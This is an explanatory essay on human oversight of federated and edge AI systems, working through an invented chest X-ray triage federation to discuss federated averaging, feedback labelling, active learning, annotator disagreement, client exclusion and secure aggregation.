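# Human Oversight of Federated and Edge AI Systems

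## Federated learning, edge devices and where people can intervene

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many separate parties, without collecting the data in one place. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. The server combines these changes, called updates, into a shared global model. Edge deployment comes after training, when the finished model runs on a device such as a phone, vehicle, camera or scanner rather than in a data centre.

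Federated learning is useful because hospitals and banks often may not pool their records, and phone owners would rather not upload everything they type. Edge deployment lets a device keep working when the network fails. But both make the model harder for people to supervise. With a conventional model, an engineer can open the training set, look up a strange record and switch off the one service that runs the model. Federated learning prevents the engineer from inspecting the records, and edge deployment means there are thousands of copies to switch off instead of one service.

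The example used here and below is invented, including its figures. Twenty hospitals jointly train a model that triages chest X-rays, meaning it sorts them by urgency. The model then runs on 2,000 portable scanners in wards, ambulances and care homes.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, often thousands of them. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round into five steps:

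1. The server selects some of the clients that are currently eligible. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data.
4. The server collects the clients' updates and combines them.
5. The server applies the combined update to the global model, and the next round begins.

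The standard rule for combining is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, the paper that also gave federated learning its name:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $t$ numbers the rounds, $K$ is the number of clients and $k$ is any one of them. Client $k$ starts from the global model $w_t$ and trains on its own $n_k$ examples, which gives the parameters $w_{t+1}^{k}$. All the clients together hold $n$ examples. The new global model $w_{t+1}$ is an average of the clients' models, weighted by each client's share of the data. This form of the formula assumes that every client takes part. If the server selects only some, the sum runs over those and $n$ counts only their examples, so that the weights still add up to one.

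Averaging the updates gives the same result. If client $k$'s update is $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$, the new global model is the old one plus the weighted average of the $\Delta_k$.

A site's weight limits how much people there can improve the global model. Suppose the 20 hospitals hold 400,000 X-rays in total. The largest has 100,000, which gives it a weight of 25%, and the smallest has 2,000, which gives it 0.5%. If radiologists at the smallest hospital spend a month correcting their labels, and the corrected data would move a parameter in their local model by 0.2, that parameter moves by 0.001 in the global model in that round. The same correction at the largest hospital would move it by 0.05.

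In step 3, the client splits its data into small batches, works out for each batch which change to the parameters would reduce the model's error, and adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction. It may go through its whole dataset several times before it reports back. McMahan and colleagues found that this extra local work cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with a baseline that communicates after every update. This reduction explains why the method caught on, but it also means that more training happens between opportunities for someone at the server to check it.

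Those moments can come often. In 2019, Avent and colleagues estimated that a typical application on phones takes on the order of 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. At 10,000 rounds in ten days, there is a new global model about every 86 seconds. Nobody approves each one. In their account, a model engineer monitors the process and decides when to stop it.

### Who takes part

Avent and colleagues distinguish two main settings. Cross-device training uses phones or other personal devices, up to ten billion in their table. Only a fraction of the devices are available at any time, 5% or more of those in a round typically drop out, and a given device will probably take part only once in a training task. The server cannot address a particular device. Cross-silo training uses a few institutions, typically 2 to 100, which are almost always available and which the server can identify by name.

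The 20 hospitals are a cross-silo federation, which makes them much easier to oversee than a network of phones. If the training at one hospital looks wrong, an engineer can call its radiology department, but the engineer has no one to call about an anonymous phone that took part only once.

According to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study of cross-silo practitioners, the best-known production systems are cross-device. Google's mobile keyboard is the usual example. Cross-silo training has received less research attention, even though it involves institutions such as hospitals and banks, where people most expect a named professional to answer for the result.

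Two variants of federated learning raise further problems for oversight. In the ordinary, or horizontal, case, every client holds the same kind of record about different people. In vertical federated learning, the clients hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and an insurer might, and the finished model needs both parties to produce a prediction. Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues (2025) call this a "double black box" in *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, because a person can inspect neither the separate outputs nor how the coordinator merges them. They knew of no research on how to support human decisions there. In peer-to-peer learning, there is no server, and clients exchange parameters with their neighbours. Avent and colleagues ask who in such a network chooses the model and who debugs it when it fails. A central authority may still have to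 do both.

### Federated training without edge devices, and the reverse

A system can use federated learning without edge AI, or the reverse, though people often discuss them together. Banks could use federated learning to train a fraud model and each run it in its own data centre. A carmaker could collect video from test vehicles, train a model on it centrally and install that model in every car it sells. A phone keyboard can combine the two, as the X-ray system does.

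Training and use are separate stages even when the same devices serve both. The models that phones download during a training round are temporary and produce nothing that the user sees. A model reaches users only through a launch process, which, according to Avent and colleagues, usually does not depend on how the engineers trained it. A person can therefore reject the model before it reaches users, even if its training was opaque.

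Federated training hinders oversight mainly because people can't see the training data. Edge deployment hinders it mainly by leaving people less time to intervene, and it also scatters the evidence of what the model did across the devices that ran it.

### Three forms of oversight

The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI name three approaches to human oversight. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until a person approves or supplies a decision. For example, the scanner releases no triage category until a radiologist confirms it. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds on its own while a person watches and can intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly describes humans on the loop as supervisors who step in only when necessary. A human in command decides whether, where and under what rules people use the system. A medical director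 who keeps the X-ray model out of children's wards is in command, even if she never looks at its outputs.

One system can use different forms of oversight at different stages. The hospitals might have an engineer on the loop during training, a committee in the loop at release, and a radiologist in the loop only for scans that are difficult for the model. Ottun's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Practical Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence with Human Oversight*, places all three forms along the pipeline from data collection to prediction and describes human-in-the-loop mechanisms in distributed AI as still a challenge.

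Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues give two reasons why human oversight is difficult in federated learning: many devices may need a person's attention, and the server is a black box. Most current research therefore puts the person at the client, where somebody can still see the data. This seems sensible but limited, because the person can influence only one client's model, such as a hospital's, and averaging it with the others then dilutes the effect of her work.

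### Correcting an output and changing the system

A radiologist who overrules the model on one patient has protected that patient. She has not changed the model. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build this difference into a framework for oversight, which they wrote partly in response to the EU's requirement that people oversee high-risk AI. They argue for at least three layers:

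- Real-time oversight means halting, modifying or overriding single outputs before they do harm. Their example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient.
- Systemic oversight means watching performance over many cases and then retraining, redesigning or restricting the system. A developer who notices drift, a change in the data or conditions that the model meets after training, works at this layer.
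- Compliance oversight means enforcing regulations and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining.

The layers describe roles, so one person can fill several. Information connects the layers. A radiologist who notices a pattern she cannot fix can report it to the developers, and the framework depends on that report reaching them.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, describes real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. That is plainly right for an individual patient but less clear for a fleet of devices. Suppose each of the 2,000 scanners takes 20 X-rays a day and a fault in the model misjudges one scan in 500. That makes 80 errors a day across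 the fleet, but only one every 25 days on any given scanner, and fewer for any given radiographer, since staff work in shifts. Every radiographer could correct every error they saw without knowing that the errors had a common cause. Someone with a view of the whole fleet would have to find the fault, and someone able to change the model would have to fix it.

### Four conditions for intervening

A person can oversee a federated or edge AI system only if she can see the relevant facts, understands them, can act in time, and has the authority to act.

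Sight comes first because the other three are useless without it. Gaube and colleagues write that monitoring suffers when cues are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems". Federated learning hides the training data by design, and edge devices that report once a day, or only when they have a connection, delay and fragment the cues.

A person can have all the numbers and still not understand them. The EDPS briefing cites a tool in the Basque Country that scores the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the scores. An engineer who inspects a hospital's update is in a worse position, because the update contains a number for each of the model's parameters. Even one of the small networks that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits had 1,663,370 parameters.

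How much time people have to intervene depends on the stage. A release committee can take weeks, while a radiographer has to decide during the patient's visit. Appointing a reviewer achieves little if she has to clear 400 cases in a morning, so the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload per shift and a measurement of how long operators take to react.

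People often have formal authority to override a system but cannot use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS briefing reports heavy workloads, unclear guidance and, in some offices, managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides. The later checklist therefore includes a "stop-the-line" power, a formal right to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. It is hard to say who would hold that right in a federation of twenty hospitals, where a doctor can stop using the model at her own hospital but may not be able to stop its use at the other nineteen.

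The best-known philosophical account uses different categories. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) requires causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers sight and understanding. Causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, covers authority and most of what time is needed for. Self-control and fitting intentions concern the overseer herself, and they can fail when everything else is in place. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could in theory override the system, but the EDPS briefing describes targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Overseeing a distributed system also strains self-control. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a person who watches over a fleet of autonomous vehicles,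 a job so uneventful that no normal person could stay focused on it.

Distributing a system usually divides the four conditions among people who do not work together, rather than removing them all. For example, the radiographer sees the patient but cannot change the model, while the engineer who can change it at the server never sees a patient.

### Intervention points in the X-ray system

The table covers the invented system from training data to withdrawal. The times are illustrative. The last column gives the condition that distribution weakens most, though it usually weakens others too.

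| Point | Who could intervene | What they see | How long they have | Condition weakened most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Radiologists at each hospital | Their own images and labels, and nothing from the other 19 hospitals | Weeks before training | Sight: nobody can compare labels across hospitals |
| Updates | The engineer who runs the server | Long lists of numbers from each hospital, or only their sum under secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides the individual updates | Minutes to hours between rounds | Understanding: the numbers do not show which images or labels produced them |
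| Release | A committee of the hospitals and the scanner's manufacturer | Test scores from each hospital, without the images behind them | Days to weeks | Authority: 20 hospitals and a company must agree who can refuse |
| Single decision | The radiographer, or a radiologist on call | The image, the model's output and the patient | Seconds to minutes | Time: the expert may be elsewhere and the connection poor |
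| Fleet monitoring | The manufacturer's safety team | Counts and error reports from the scanners, mostly without confirmed diagnoses | Days to weeks | Sight: the evidence stays on the devices and in separate hospital records |
| Withdrawal | The manufacturer for the whole fleet, each hospital for its own scanners | Complaints, incident reports and a list of the scanners that have confirmed the stop order | Hours, or longer for scanners that are offline | Authority: no single hospital can stop the fleet |

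Human oversight at the release stage is weaker than it looks, because the test scores come from the same hospitals that supplied the labels. It looks like the strongest row in the table because the committee has time, its members are named, and refusing a release causes little more than a delay.

Suppose one hospital has for years wrongly marked a certain kind of partly collapsed lung as non-urgent. Its radiologists see nothing odd in this because it is their usual practice. The engineer sees an update that differs somewhat from the others, but updates from hospitals with different patients always do. At release, the model scores well on that hospital's test images because their labels contain the same mistake. The first person with a real chance of noticing may be a radiographer in an ambulance whose patient is obviously sicker than the screen indicates. She can overrule the scanner, but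 a change to the model depends on her having somewhere to send the case and on the recipient being able to connect it with the few similar cases from other scanners.

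## Human labels and feedback in federated training

When a radiographer overrules the scanner, the scan gains a human judgement of the kind needed for federated training. Most data on devices has no such judgement. The scanner stores the image and the model's output, while the diagnosis appears later in a hospital record, if it appears at all. Keyboards are an unusually easy case because the next word someone types is the correct answer to the model's previous prediction.

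The X-ray model needs labels, the correct answers it should learn to give. A conventional developer would send the images to paid annotators, but in a federation the images have to stay where they are. *Federated Learning with Noisy User Feedback* (Sharma, Ramakrishna et al., 2022) points out that most earlier research avoided this problem by dividing already labelled datasets among simulated devices.

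The obvious remedy is to have people at each client label the data there. The hospitals in the X-ray federation could do this because they all employ radiologists, but it would be slow. At one minute per image, the 400,000 X-rays would take 6,667 hours, or about four years of one radiologist's working time. In cross-device training, the device's owner is usually the only person available to label the data. She can say which song she wanted to hear, but not whether her watch has recorded an irregular heartbeat.

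### Feedback from accepting or rejecting an output

A device can record people's ordinary reactions to a model's outputs as feedback. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a voice assistant for "Bohemian Rhapsody". If she lets the song play, the device counts that as positive feedback, and if she interrupts and asks again, as negative. Either reaction can mislead, because she might be happy to let a different Queen song play, or might interrupt the right one because she changed her mind.

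Their method works as follows:

1. Developers train a weak starting model on a small labelled dataset at the server and send it to the clients.
2. On each device, the model predicts a label for each item.
3. If the user accepts the prediction, the device treats it as the true label.
4. If she rejects it, the device records only that this label is wrong.
5. Each client trains on both kinds of record, and the server averages the results as usual.

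A rejection is worth more when there are few possible labels. With two labels, rejecting one gives you the other. With twenty, nineteen remain.

To find out how reliable such feedback is, the researchers showed texts and predicted labels to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Fifty workers judged whether the model had correctly classified phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. Forty judged whether it had assigned news articles to the right one of 20 topics. The workers' feedback was wrong 27.13% of the time for the films and 33.9% for the news, although every worker had at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more.

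Sharma and colleagues describe a user by two probabilities, $\gamma$ for accepting a correct prediction and $\delta$ for rejecting a wrong one. The averages were $\gamma = 0.76$ and $\delta = 0.70$ for the films, and $\gamma = 0.79$ and $\delta = 0.55$ for the news. The news workers therefore caught little more than half of the model's errors.

The starting model classified about 59% of the news articles correctly. Out of 100 predictions, workers like these would accept about 47 of the 59 correct ones and 18 of the 41 wrong ones. The device would then train on these 65 predictions as if they were all correct, although 28% of them are wrong. That is better than the 41% error rate from trusting every prediction, but a hospital would be unlikely to accept it in a dataset it had bought.

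For the training experiments, the researchers simulated the users. They divided the texts among 15 clients, and a program accepted or rejected each prediction with the probabilities measured on Mechanical Turk. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent.

| What the clients trained on | News (20 labels) | Films (2 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 59.14 | 77.37 |
| The model's own predictions, without feedback | 60.79 | 77.26 |
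| Noisy acceptances | 62.10 | 79.79 |
| Noisy acceptances and rejections | 65.01 | 85.17 |
| Error-free acceptances and rejections | 75.13 | 88.58 |
| True labels | 82.12 | 89.12 |

Noisy feedback closed about two thirds of the gap between the starting model and full labelling on the film task, but only about a quarter on the news task. Triage into several levels of urgency falls between the two tasks, closer to the film task.

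The experiments also show when feedback fails to improve a model. With both probabilities at 0.5, accuracy stayed within a hundredth of a percentage point of the starting model on both tasks. With both at 0.3, accuracy on the films fell to 71.99%, below its starting point. Users who gave false feedback almost every time, which amounts to poisoning if deliberate, lowered it to 64.85%. More relevant to a hospital, feedback from users who accepted nearly everything did not improve the film model, leaving its accuracy at 77.16%.

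These 2022 results come from an idealised setting in which every client had the same mix of labels, and the researchers left a trial with live users to later work. Film reviews on Mechanical Turk also have little in common with X-rays in an ambulance. The figures may not transfer, but there is still reason to measure $\delta$ before training on feedback, because a high acceptance rate can mean either that the model is good or that nobody is checking its output.

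A badly designed screen can record users as accepting labels they never considered. In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023) asked 18 volunteers to label pictures of cats and dogs. Each screen stayed up for four seconds, whether it showed one, three, six or nine pictures. Once the model had learned enough to make predictions, the screen showed them as pre-selected answers. The system stored any answer a participant left unchanged as their label, even if they had not looked at the picture.

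The experiment was not federated, but a scanner could easily introduce the same error by recording an untouched triage category as a confirmed one. A simple fix is for the scanner to log whether the radiographer confirmed the category, changed it or did neither, and for the hospital to leave the untouched cases out of training.

### Choosing which cases to ask about

Expert time is scarce, so in active learning an algorithm picks the cases from which the model would learn most, and people label only those. *FAST* (2025) sets out the standard federated version. In the first round, each client picks a few cases at random and people there label them. The clients then train a global model together. From the second round on, each client uses that model to score its remaining unlabelled cases, and people label the ones with the highest scores. Training and labelling alternate until the labelling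 budget runs out, as *Federated Active Learning Under Extreme Non-IID and Global Class Imbalance* (2026) also describes.

A common score is entropy, a measure of how unsure the model is:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability the model assigns to label $c$. If it rates a scan as 50% likely to be urgent, $H$ is 1, the maximum for two labels. At 95%, $H$ is 0.29, and the scan goes to the back of the queue.

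Tegen and colleagues compared two ways of having people label pictures of cats and dogs. In one, participants saw every picture and chose what to correct. In the other, the system saved them effort by using entropy to select which pictures to show, on average 62% of them. With one picture at a time, the two methods performed similarly, though showing everything was perhaps slightly better. As the number of pictures rose, selection worked better because people could concentrate on fewer of them. Even with selection, people's labels were worse at nine pictures in four seconds than in the easier stages.

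For oversight, though, entropy has a serious weakness, because it directs people to cases where the model is unsure and misses those where it is confidently wrong. The hospital that has for years marked a kind of partly collapsed lung as non-urgent has taught the model to do so with confidence, so these scans score low and no radiologist receives them. In the experiment by Tegen and colleagues, the model was right on 64% of the pictures that the system showed people and 85% of those it withheld. The selection was sensible, but nobody saw the withheld predictions that were wrong, which were about 15% of those withheld.

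A hospital that wants its labelling to double as a check on the model should therefore spend part of the budget on randomly chosen scans. Random sampling is an expensive way to find rare faults. If the model misjudges one scan in 500, a random sample of 500 has only a 63% chance of including any of the misjudged scans.

Federation adds a problem of coordination, because no client knows what the others are labelling. Mohr and Weinshall (2026), in *Coordination on a Budget*, show that this wastes the most effort when the clients' data are alike, which is normally the easy case for federated learning. They divide the data into groups of similar items and count how many groups the labelled items cover. If $K$ similar clients choose independently, and each has probability $a_m$ of picking something from group $m$, the expected number of redundant labels is

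$$\sum_{m}\left[K a_m - \left(1-(1-a_m)^K\right)\right]$$

The first term is the expected number of clients that label something from the group, and the term in round brackets is the probability that at least one does. Suppose there are 100 kinds of chest X-ray, and each of the 20 hospitals labels one scan from each of five kinds chosen at random. Then $a_m = 0.05$ for every kind. A coordinator could have made the hospitals' 100 labels cover all 100 kinds, but without one they cover only about 64, and the other 36 labels repeat a kind that another hospital has already labelled.

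Mohr and Weinshall tested a remedy in which the server compares image embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together for similar images) and chooses which images to label across all clients. They gave four similar clients a total budget of 100 labels on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. With one selection method, accuracy was 41.3% when the server coordinated the choice and 27.3% when each client chose alone from the same embeddings. With 1,000 labels, the difference shrank to 1.4 percentage points (51.2% against 49.8%).

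When the clients' data differed strongly, they duplicated less, and coordination helped less and sometimes did harm. On a larger image collection with 1,000 labels, a pipeline in which every client worked independently reached 56.5%, while the coordinated one reached 49.7%. Twenty hospitals with different patients might do better to work independently, at least by this measure.

The server also needs some information about the images to coordinate, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct an image from its embedding. Mohr and Weinshall therefore tried a version in which clients send only summaries, such as the centre and size of each group of similar images. In one comparison on CIFAR-100 with 100 labels, this did as well as full sharing with the same selection method (37.8% against 37.7%). Their other summary-based method did worse relative to full sharing.

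All the labels in these tests came from the benchmarks, so the tests included no annotator errors or disagreements. With real radiologists, redundant labels have a value that the formula leaves out. When two hospitals label the same kind of scan, someone who can compare their labels can notice whether they label it differently.

### Synthetic samples for labelling at the server

Most human labeling and feedback happens at the client, and its effect is then diluted when the clients' updates are averaged. A person at the server could correct the global model directly but has no data to look at. According to Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, methods for the server therefore often need extra assumptions. Their example is a method that generates synthetic samples for people to review and label, then fine-tunes the global model by training it a little further on those samples.

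In the X-ray federation, a generator would produce artificial chest X-rays, a panel of radiologists would label them, and the engineer would train the global model on the labeled images. A correction made at the server can have its full effect even if the hospital that asked for it is small. But it may not last, because if training continues at hospitals that still have the old labels, their updates will pull the model back toward those labels.

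The method also depends on the artificial scans resembling real ones. A generator usually reproduces common cases better than rare ones, and the rare ones are where a panel would be most useful. Realism matters more here than when engineers use synthetic data for debugging, because the panel's answers help train the model, while debugging samples only have to reveal a fault. An artificial scan has no patient, so no later diagnosis can show whether the panel was right. The generator must also not reproduce a real patient's X-ray from its training data, because that would expose the data the federation was set up to protect.

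### Paying people to take part

Labelling data takes work, and most people outside an institution have no particular reason to do it for someone else's model. Ottun tested a possible solution, which the thesis calls social-aware federated learning, in a user study at the University of Tartu. The method uses social relations and task delegation to guide which data go into training, and it rewards people for taking part.

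In the first of the study's two phases, participants bid in an auction that priced tasks by the sensor involved and how private the data were. In the second, they received tasks through a prototype phone app and could outsource them. Ottun compared what people earned under two conditions, examined what they did with outsourced tasks, and measured how participation affected training efficiency and model accuracy. Ottun concludes that the approach improves data quality and model performance.

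People will put a price on contributing to a shared model, and a federation can let them trade the work among themselves. Bids and earnings are useful evidence of willingness to take part, but they don't measure label quality, since a person can accept a task, collect the money and supply a bad label. A more accurate model doesn't prove the labels are good either, because it may simply have had more data. A better test would have experts check a sample of the labels without knowing who supplied them.

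The study is even less relevant to oversight. Someone who takes over a task from a friend sees only that task and cannot see the global model or stop its training. Delegation may also make errors harder to trace, because the device's owner no longer knows how the label was chosen. If the task involves looking at the data, delegating it means showing the data to someone else. That may be acceptable for a photograph of a street, but a hospital would need a legal basis to do it with a patient's scan.

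### When annotators disagree

So far we have assumed that each case has a correct label that a careful person would find. Suppose instead that radiologists at hospital A call 90% of borderline scans urgent and those at hospital B call 10% urgent. Each hospital contributes 100 such scans, and the model cannot identify a scan's hospital from the image.

Training usually minimises a quantity called cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the label in the data. If $q$ is the probability of "urgent" that the model gives to a borderline scan, the average over both hospitals is

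$$L(q) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.9\ln q + 0.1\ln(1-q)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.1\ln q + 0.9\ln(1-q)\right]$$

This simplifies to $-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln q + \ln(1-q)\right]$, which is smallest at $q = 0.5$. The pooled model therefore gives every borderline scan a 50% chance of being urgent, which matches neither hospital's rate. If the scanner has to give a yes or no, a tiny change in $q$ determines whether it flags all 200 scans or none, and either way it contradicts the radiologists' labels on 100 of them. Two separate models, one per hospital, would contradict the labels on only 20 scans.

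With unequal hospitals, the larger one wins. Let A be the largest hospital in the federation, with 25% of the data, and B the smallest, with 0.5%, and suppose that borderline scans are equally common at both. Taking these two alone, the best value of $q$ is 0.88. The scanner would flag every borderline scan at B, where the radiologists consider nine out of ten of them non-urgent, and nobody would have decided that A's practice was the better one. (Federated averaging only approximates training on pooled data, so the real numbers would differ somewhat.)

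Active learning makes this worse. A scan's entropy is highest at $q = 0.5$, so the algorithm keeps sending borderline scans to the radiologists at both hospitals. They keep labelling these scans as they always have, so more labels don't move $q$ away from 0.5 and the federation wastes its scarcest resource, the radiologists' time.

People also disagree when they compare outputs instead of labelling cases. If a model drafts the text of a radiology report, there is no single correct draft, so developers may show a radiologist two drafts and ask which is better. A reward model then learns a score $r$ for each draft, commonly with the Bradley–Terry formula:

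$$P(\text{X preferred to Y}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_X - r_Y)}}$$

In a federated version, each hospital trains the reward model on its own comparisons and sends only the update. Suppose radiologists at hospital A prefer the shorter draft 90% of the time and those at hospital B prefer it 10% of the time. A reward model trained only on A's comparisons would score short drafts higher by $\ln 9$, about 2.2, and one trained only on B's would score long drafts higher by the same amount. If both hospitals contribute equal numbers of comparisons, the pooled model would score short and long drafts equally. A drafting model trained on these scores would learn nothing about length, even though nearly every radiologist has a clear preference about it.

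How to respond depends on why the hospitals differ. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that research should separate genuine variation in human judgement from annotation error. They propose accounting for this variation throughout active learning, when choosing cases, choosing annotators and deciding what form the label takes. For instance, a hospital could store "urgent according to seven out of ten radiologists" instead of a single "yes".

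In the example, hospital A might be an hour's drive from the nearest specialist, so its doctors have good reason to act early. The model could then learn both practices if the hospital were one of its inputs. Alternatively, A's radiologists might be following an outdated guideline, which would produce the same training data, but in that case the hospital should correct its labels.

A shared reference set would at least show whether the radiologists differ or only their patients do. Radiologists at both hospitals would label the same 100 scans, taken from a public collection or made for the purpose. If those at A call 90 of them urgent and those at B call 10, the radiologists differ. If both groups call about 50 urgent, A's own patients are probably sicker. Synthetic scans might be quite useful here, because the comparison works even when nobody knows the true answer.

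Another approach is to track how good each annotator is. *On the disagreement problem in Human-in-the-Loop federated machine learning* (Huelser et al., 2025) presents a framework that constantly measures the quality of experts' input and involves people only when needed. Huelser and colleagues report that it reduced the cost of labelling in an image classification problem.

This should work well when experts differ in care or skill. It is riskier when they differ in judgement, and the risk depends largely on how quality is defined. If quality means agreement with the majority, a hospital that has correctly adopted a new guideline before the other nineteen will score badly. If it means agreement with confirmed diagnoses, somebody has to collect those diagnoses, which brings back the shortage of labels. Asking people only when needed has a similar problem, because a model that has learned the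 majority's habit will not flag it for human review.

### Letting clients exclude each other

If the hospitals can't agree, B may simply want to stop learning from A. Rosendal and Oprescu (2026), in *A Taxonomy and Resolution Strategy for Client-Level Disagreements in Federated Learning*, classify demands of this kind. Their subject is who trains with whom, and the motives may be legal or commercial, as with competing airlines that share a maintenance model. They distinguish five types of exclusion:

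- Full: a client withdraws from the federation.
- Inbound: a client refuses the contributions of particular others.
- Outbound: a client keeps its own contribution out of particular others' models.
- Bidirectional: two clients cut each other off in both directions.
- Partial data: a client takes part but withholds some of its data.

A client can be excluded temporarily or indefinitely. The exclusion can be shallow, affecting only future rounds, or deep, removing the client's past contributions as well. Deep exclusion is much harder. In one simulation, the server recombines the old models without the excluded client, which requires it to have kept each client's contribution. It could not have kept them under secure aggregation, which hides individual contributions from the server.

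The simple way to implement an inbound exclusion is to leave A out when the server computes B's model, but this fails after one round. An example with a third hospital, C, which is willing to learn from everyone, shows why. The three hospitals have equal weights, and the model has a single parameter that starts at 0 for each of them.

In the first round, hospital A's training raises the parameter to 3, while B's and C's leave it at 0. The server averages B and C for B, which gives 0, and averages all three for A and C, which gives 1. In the second round, C starts from 1, changes nothing and sends back 1. The server averages B and C for B, which gives 0.5. A has influenced B through C, although the server never included A in B's average. If the hospitals sent only changes instead of whole models, this influence would be less direct, but C would still compute its change from a starting point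 that A had shifted.

Rosendal and Oprescu prevent this with separate tracks, which are versions of the model that the server never mixes. One track includes only B and C, and the other includes all three hospitals. C trains both versions and sends a separate update for each, so nothing it learned from A enters the track for B and C. B also trains the three-hospital track in the background, without using the result, so that A and C still receive a contribution from B that started from the same model as their own.

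Exclusions require extra training. With three hospitals and one exclusion, each round takes five local training runs instead of three. If each of the 20 hospitals excluded a different hospital, there would be 20 tracks of 19 members each, and 380 runs per round instead of 20. The server merges tracks that have the same members, but no two of these would match. In the paper's simulations, the server needed less than a millisecond per round to work out the tracks, and training at the clients took most of the time. The simulations ran up to 50 clients on one machine without network delays, so the overhead of sending all these models back and forth is still an open question.

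Tracks can also weaken privacy. In the first round after a split, both tracks start from the same model. B then holds one average that includes A and one that doesn't, and can estimate A's contribution from the difference. Rosendal and Oprescu mention this risk, and also the risk that clients demand many exclusions just to exhaust the others' resources. They conclude that a federation needs rules on who may exclude whom.

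Excluding all of A's data seems too blunt a response to the disagreement over borderline scans. B would avoid A's habit but lose the benefit of A's 100,000 X-rays, most of which are not borderline and are read the same way by both hospitals. B would lose less under a partial exclusion, in which A could withhold its borderline scans and contribute the rest. The scanners at B would then follow B's practice more closely, so if B underestimates how urgent the borderline cases are, those patients would keep waiting too long. To find out whether it does, the hospitals would have to compare what happened to the patients afterwards.

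## Inspecting training when the data and updates are hidden

Hospitals A and B know that they disagree, but the engineer who runs the server usually starts with less information. Suppose the X-ray model's accuracy has dropped at three hospitals, and she has to find out why without seeing any X-rays.

Engineers working on a conventional model can look at the data directly. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) lists six reasons why they do this. Before training, they check random examples for wrong formats and value ranges. When a model makes mistakes, they look at the examples it got wrong, at unknown labels or words, and at examples from users for whom it works badly. They also have people label examples, and they look for cases that are common in use but missing from the training data.

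In federated learning, the engineer receives only the model's parameters and summary statistics, so she may be able to detect a problem but not find its cause. For example, if a software update swapped black and white in the images from some scanners, she would see accuracy fall but could not look at the images, where the error would be obvious.

She could still examine the hospitals' updates. Nobody can recognise an X-ray in an update by eye, but the update's size and direction show whether one hospital is pulling the model in a different direction from the other hospitals. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates as well.

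### Secure aggregation with masks

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that someone who inspects a phone's latest update can sometimes learn individual words its owner typed. They designed a protocol that hides the individual updates and gives the server only their sum, which is enough to compute the average it needs.

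Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the updates 3, 5 and 4 for a single parameter. A and B share the mask 7, A and C share 2, and B and C share 6.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +7 +2 | 12 |
| B | 5 | −7 +6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | −2 −6 | −4 |
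| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The masks cancel and the server gets the correct sum. (That A's masked value is also 12 is a coincidence.) In general, client $u$ with update $x_u$ sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod{R}$$

where $s_{u,v}$ is the mask that clients $u$ and $v$ share. The "mod $R$" means that numbers wrap around at $R$, like the hours on a clock. With $R = 100$, C's value of −4 becomes 96, and 12 + 4 + 96 = 112 wraps around to 12. If the clients draw each mask evenly from 0 to 99, every masked value is equally likely whatever the update was, so a masked value on its own tells the server nothing.

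The masks don't all cancel if a client drops out. If C's connection fails after the hospitals have agreed on their masks, the 2 and the 6 remain, and A's and B's values add up to 16 instead of 8. To allow for this, each client splits its secret key into shares beforehand and distributes them among the others. A set minimum number of shares is enough to rebuild the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. With enough of C's shares, the server can work out C's masks and remove them.

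But C may only be slow. If its masked value of −4 arrives after the server has rebuilt C's masks, the server can remove them and read C's update of 4. To prevent this, each client adds a second, individual mask. As *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains, the remaining clients then help the server remove either the shared masks of a client that dropped out or the individual mask of one that stayed.

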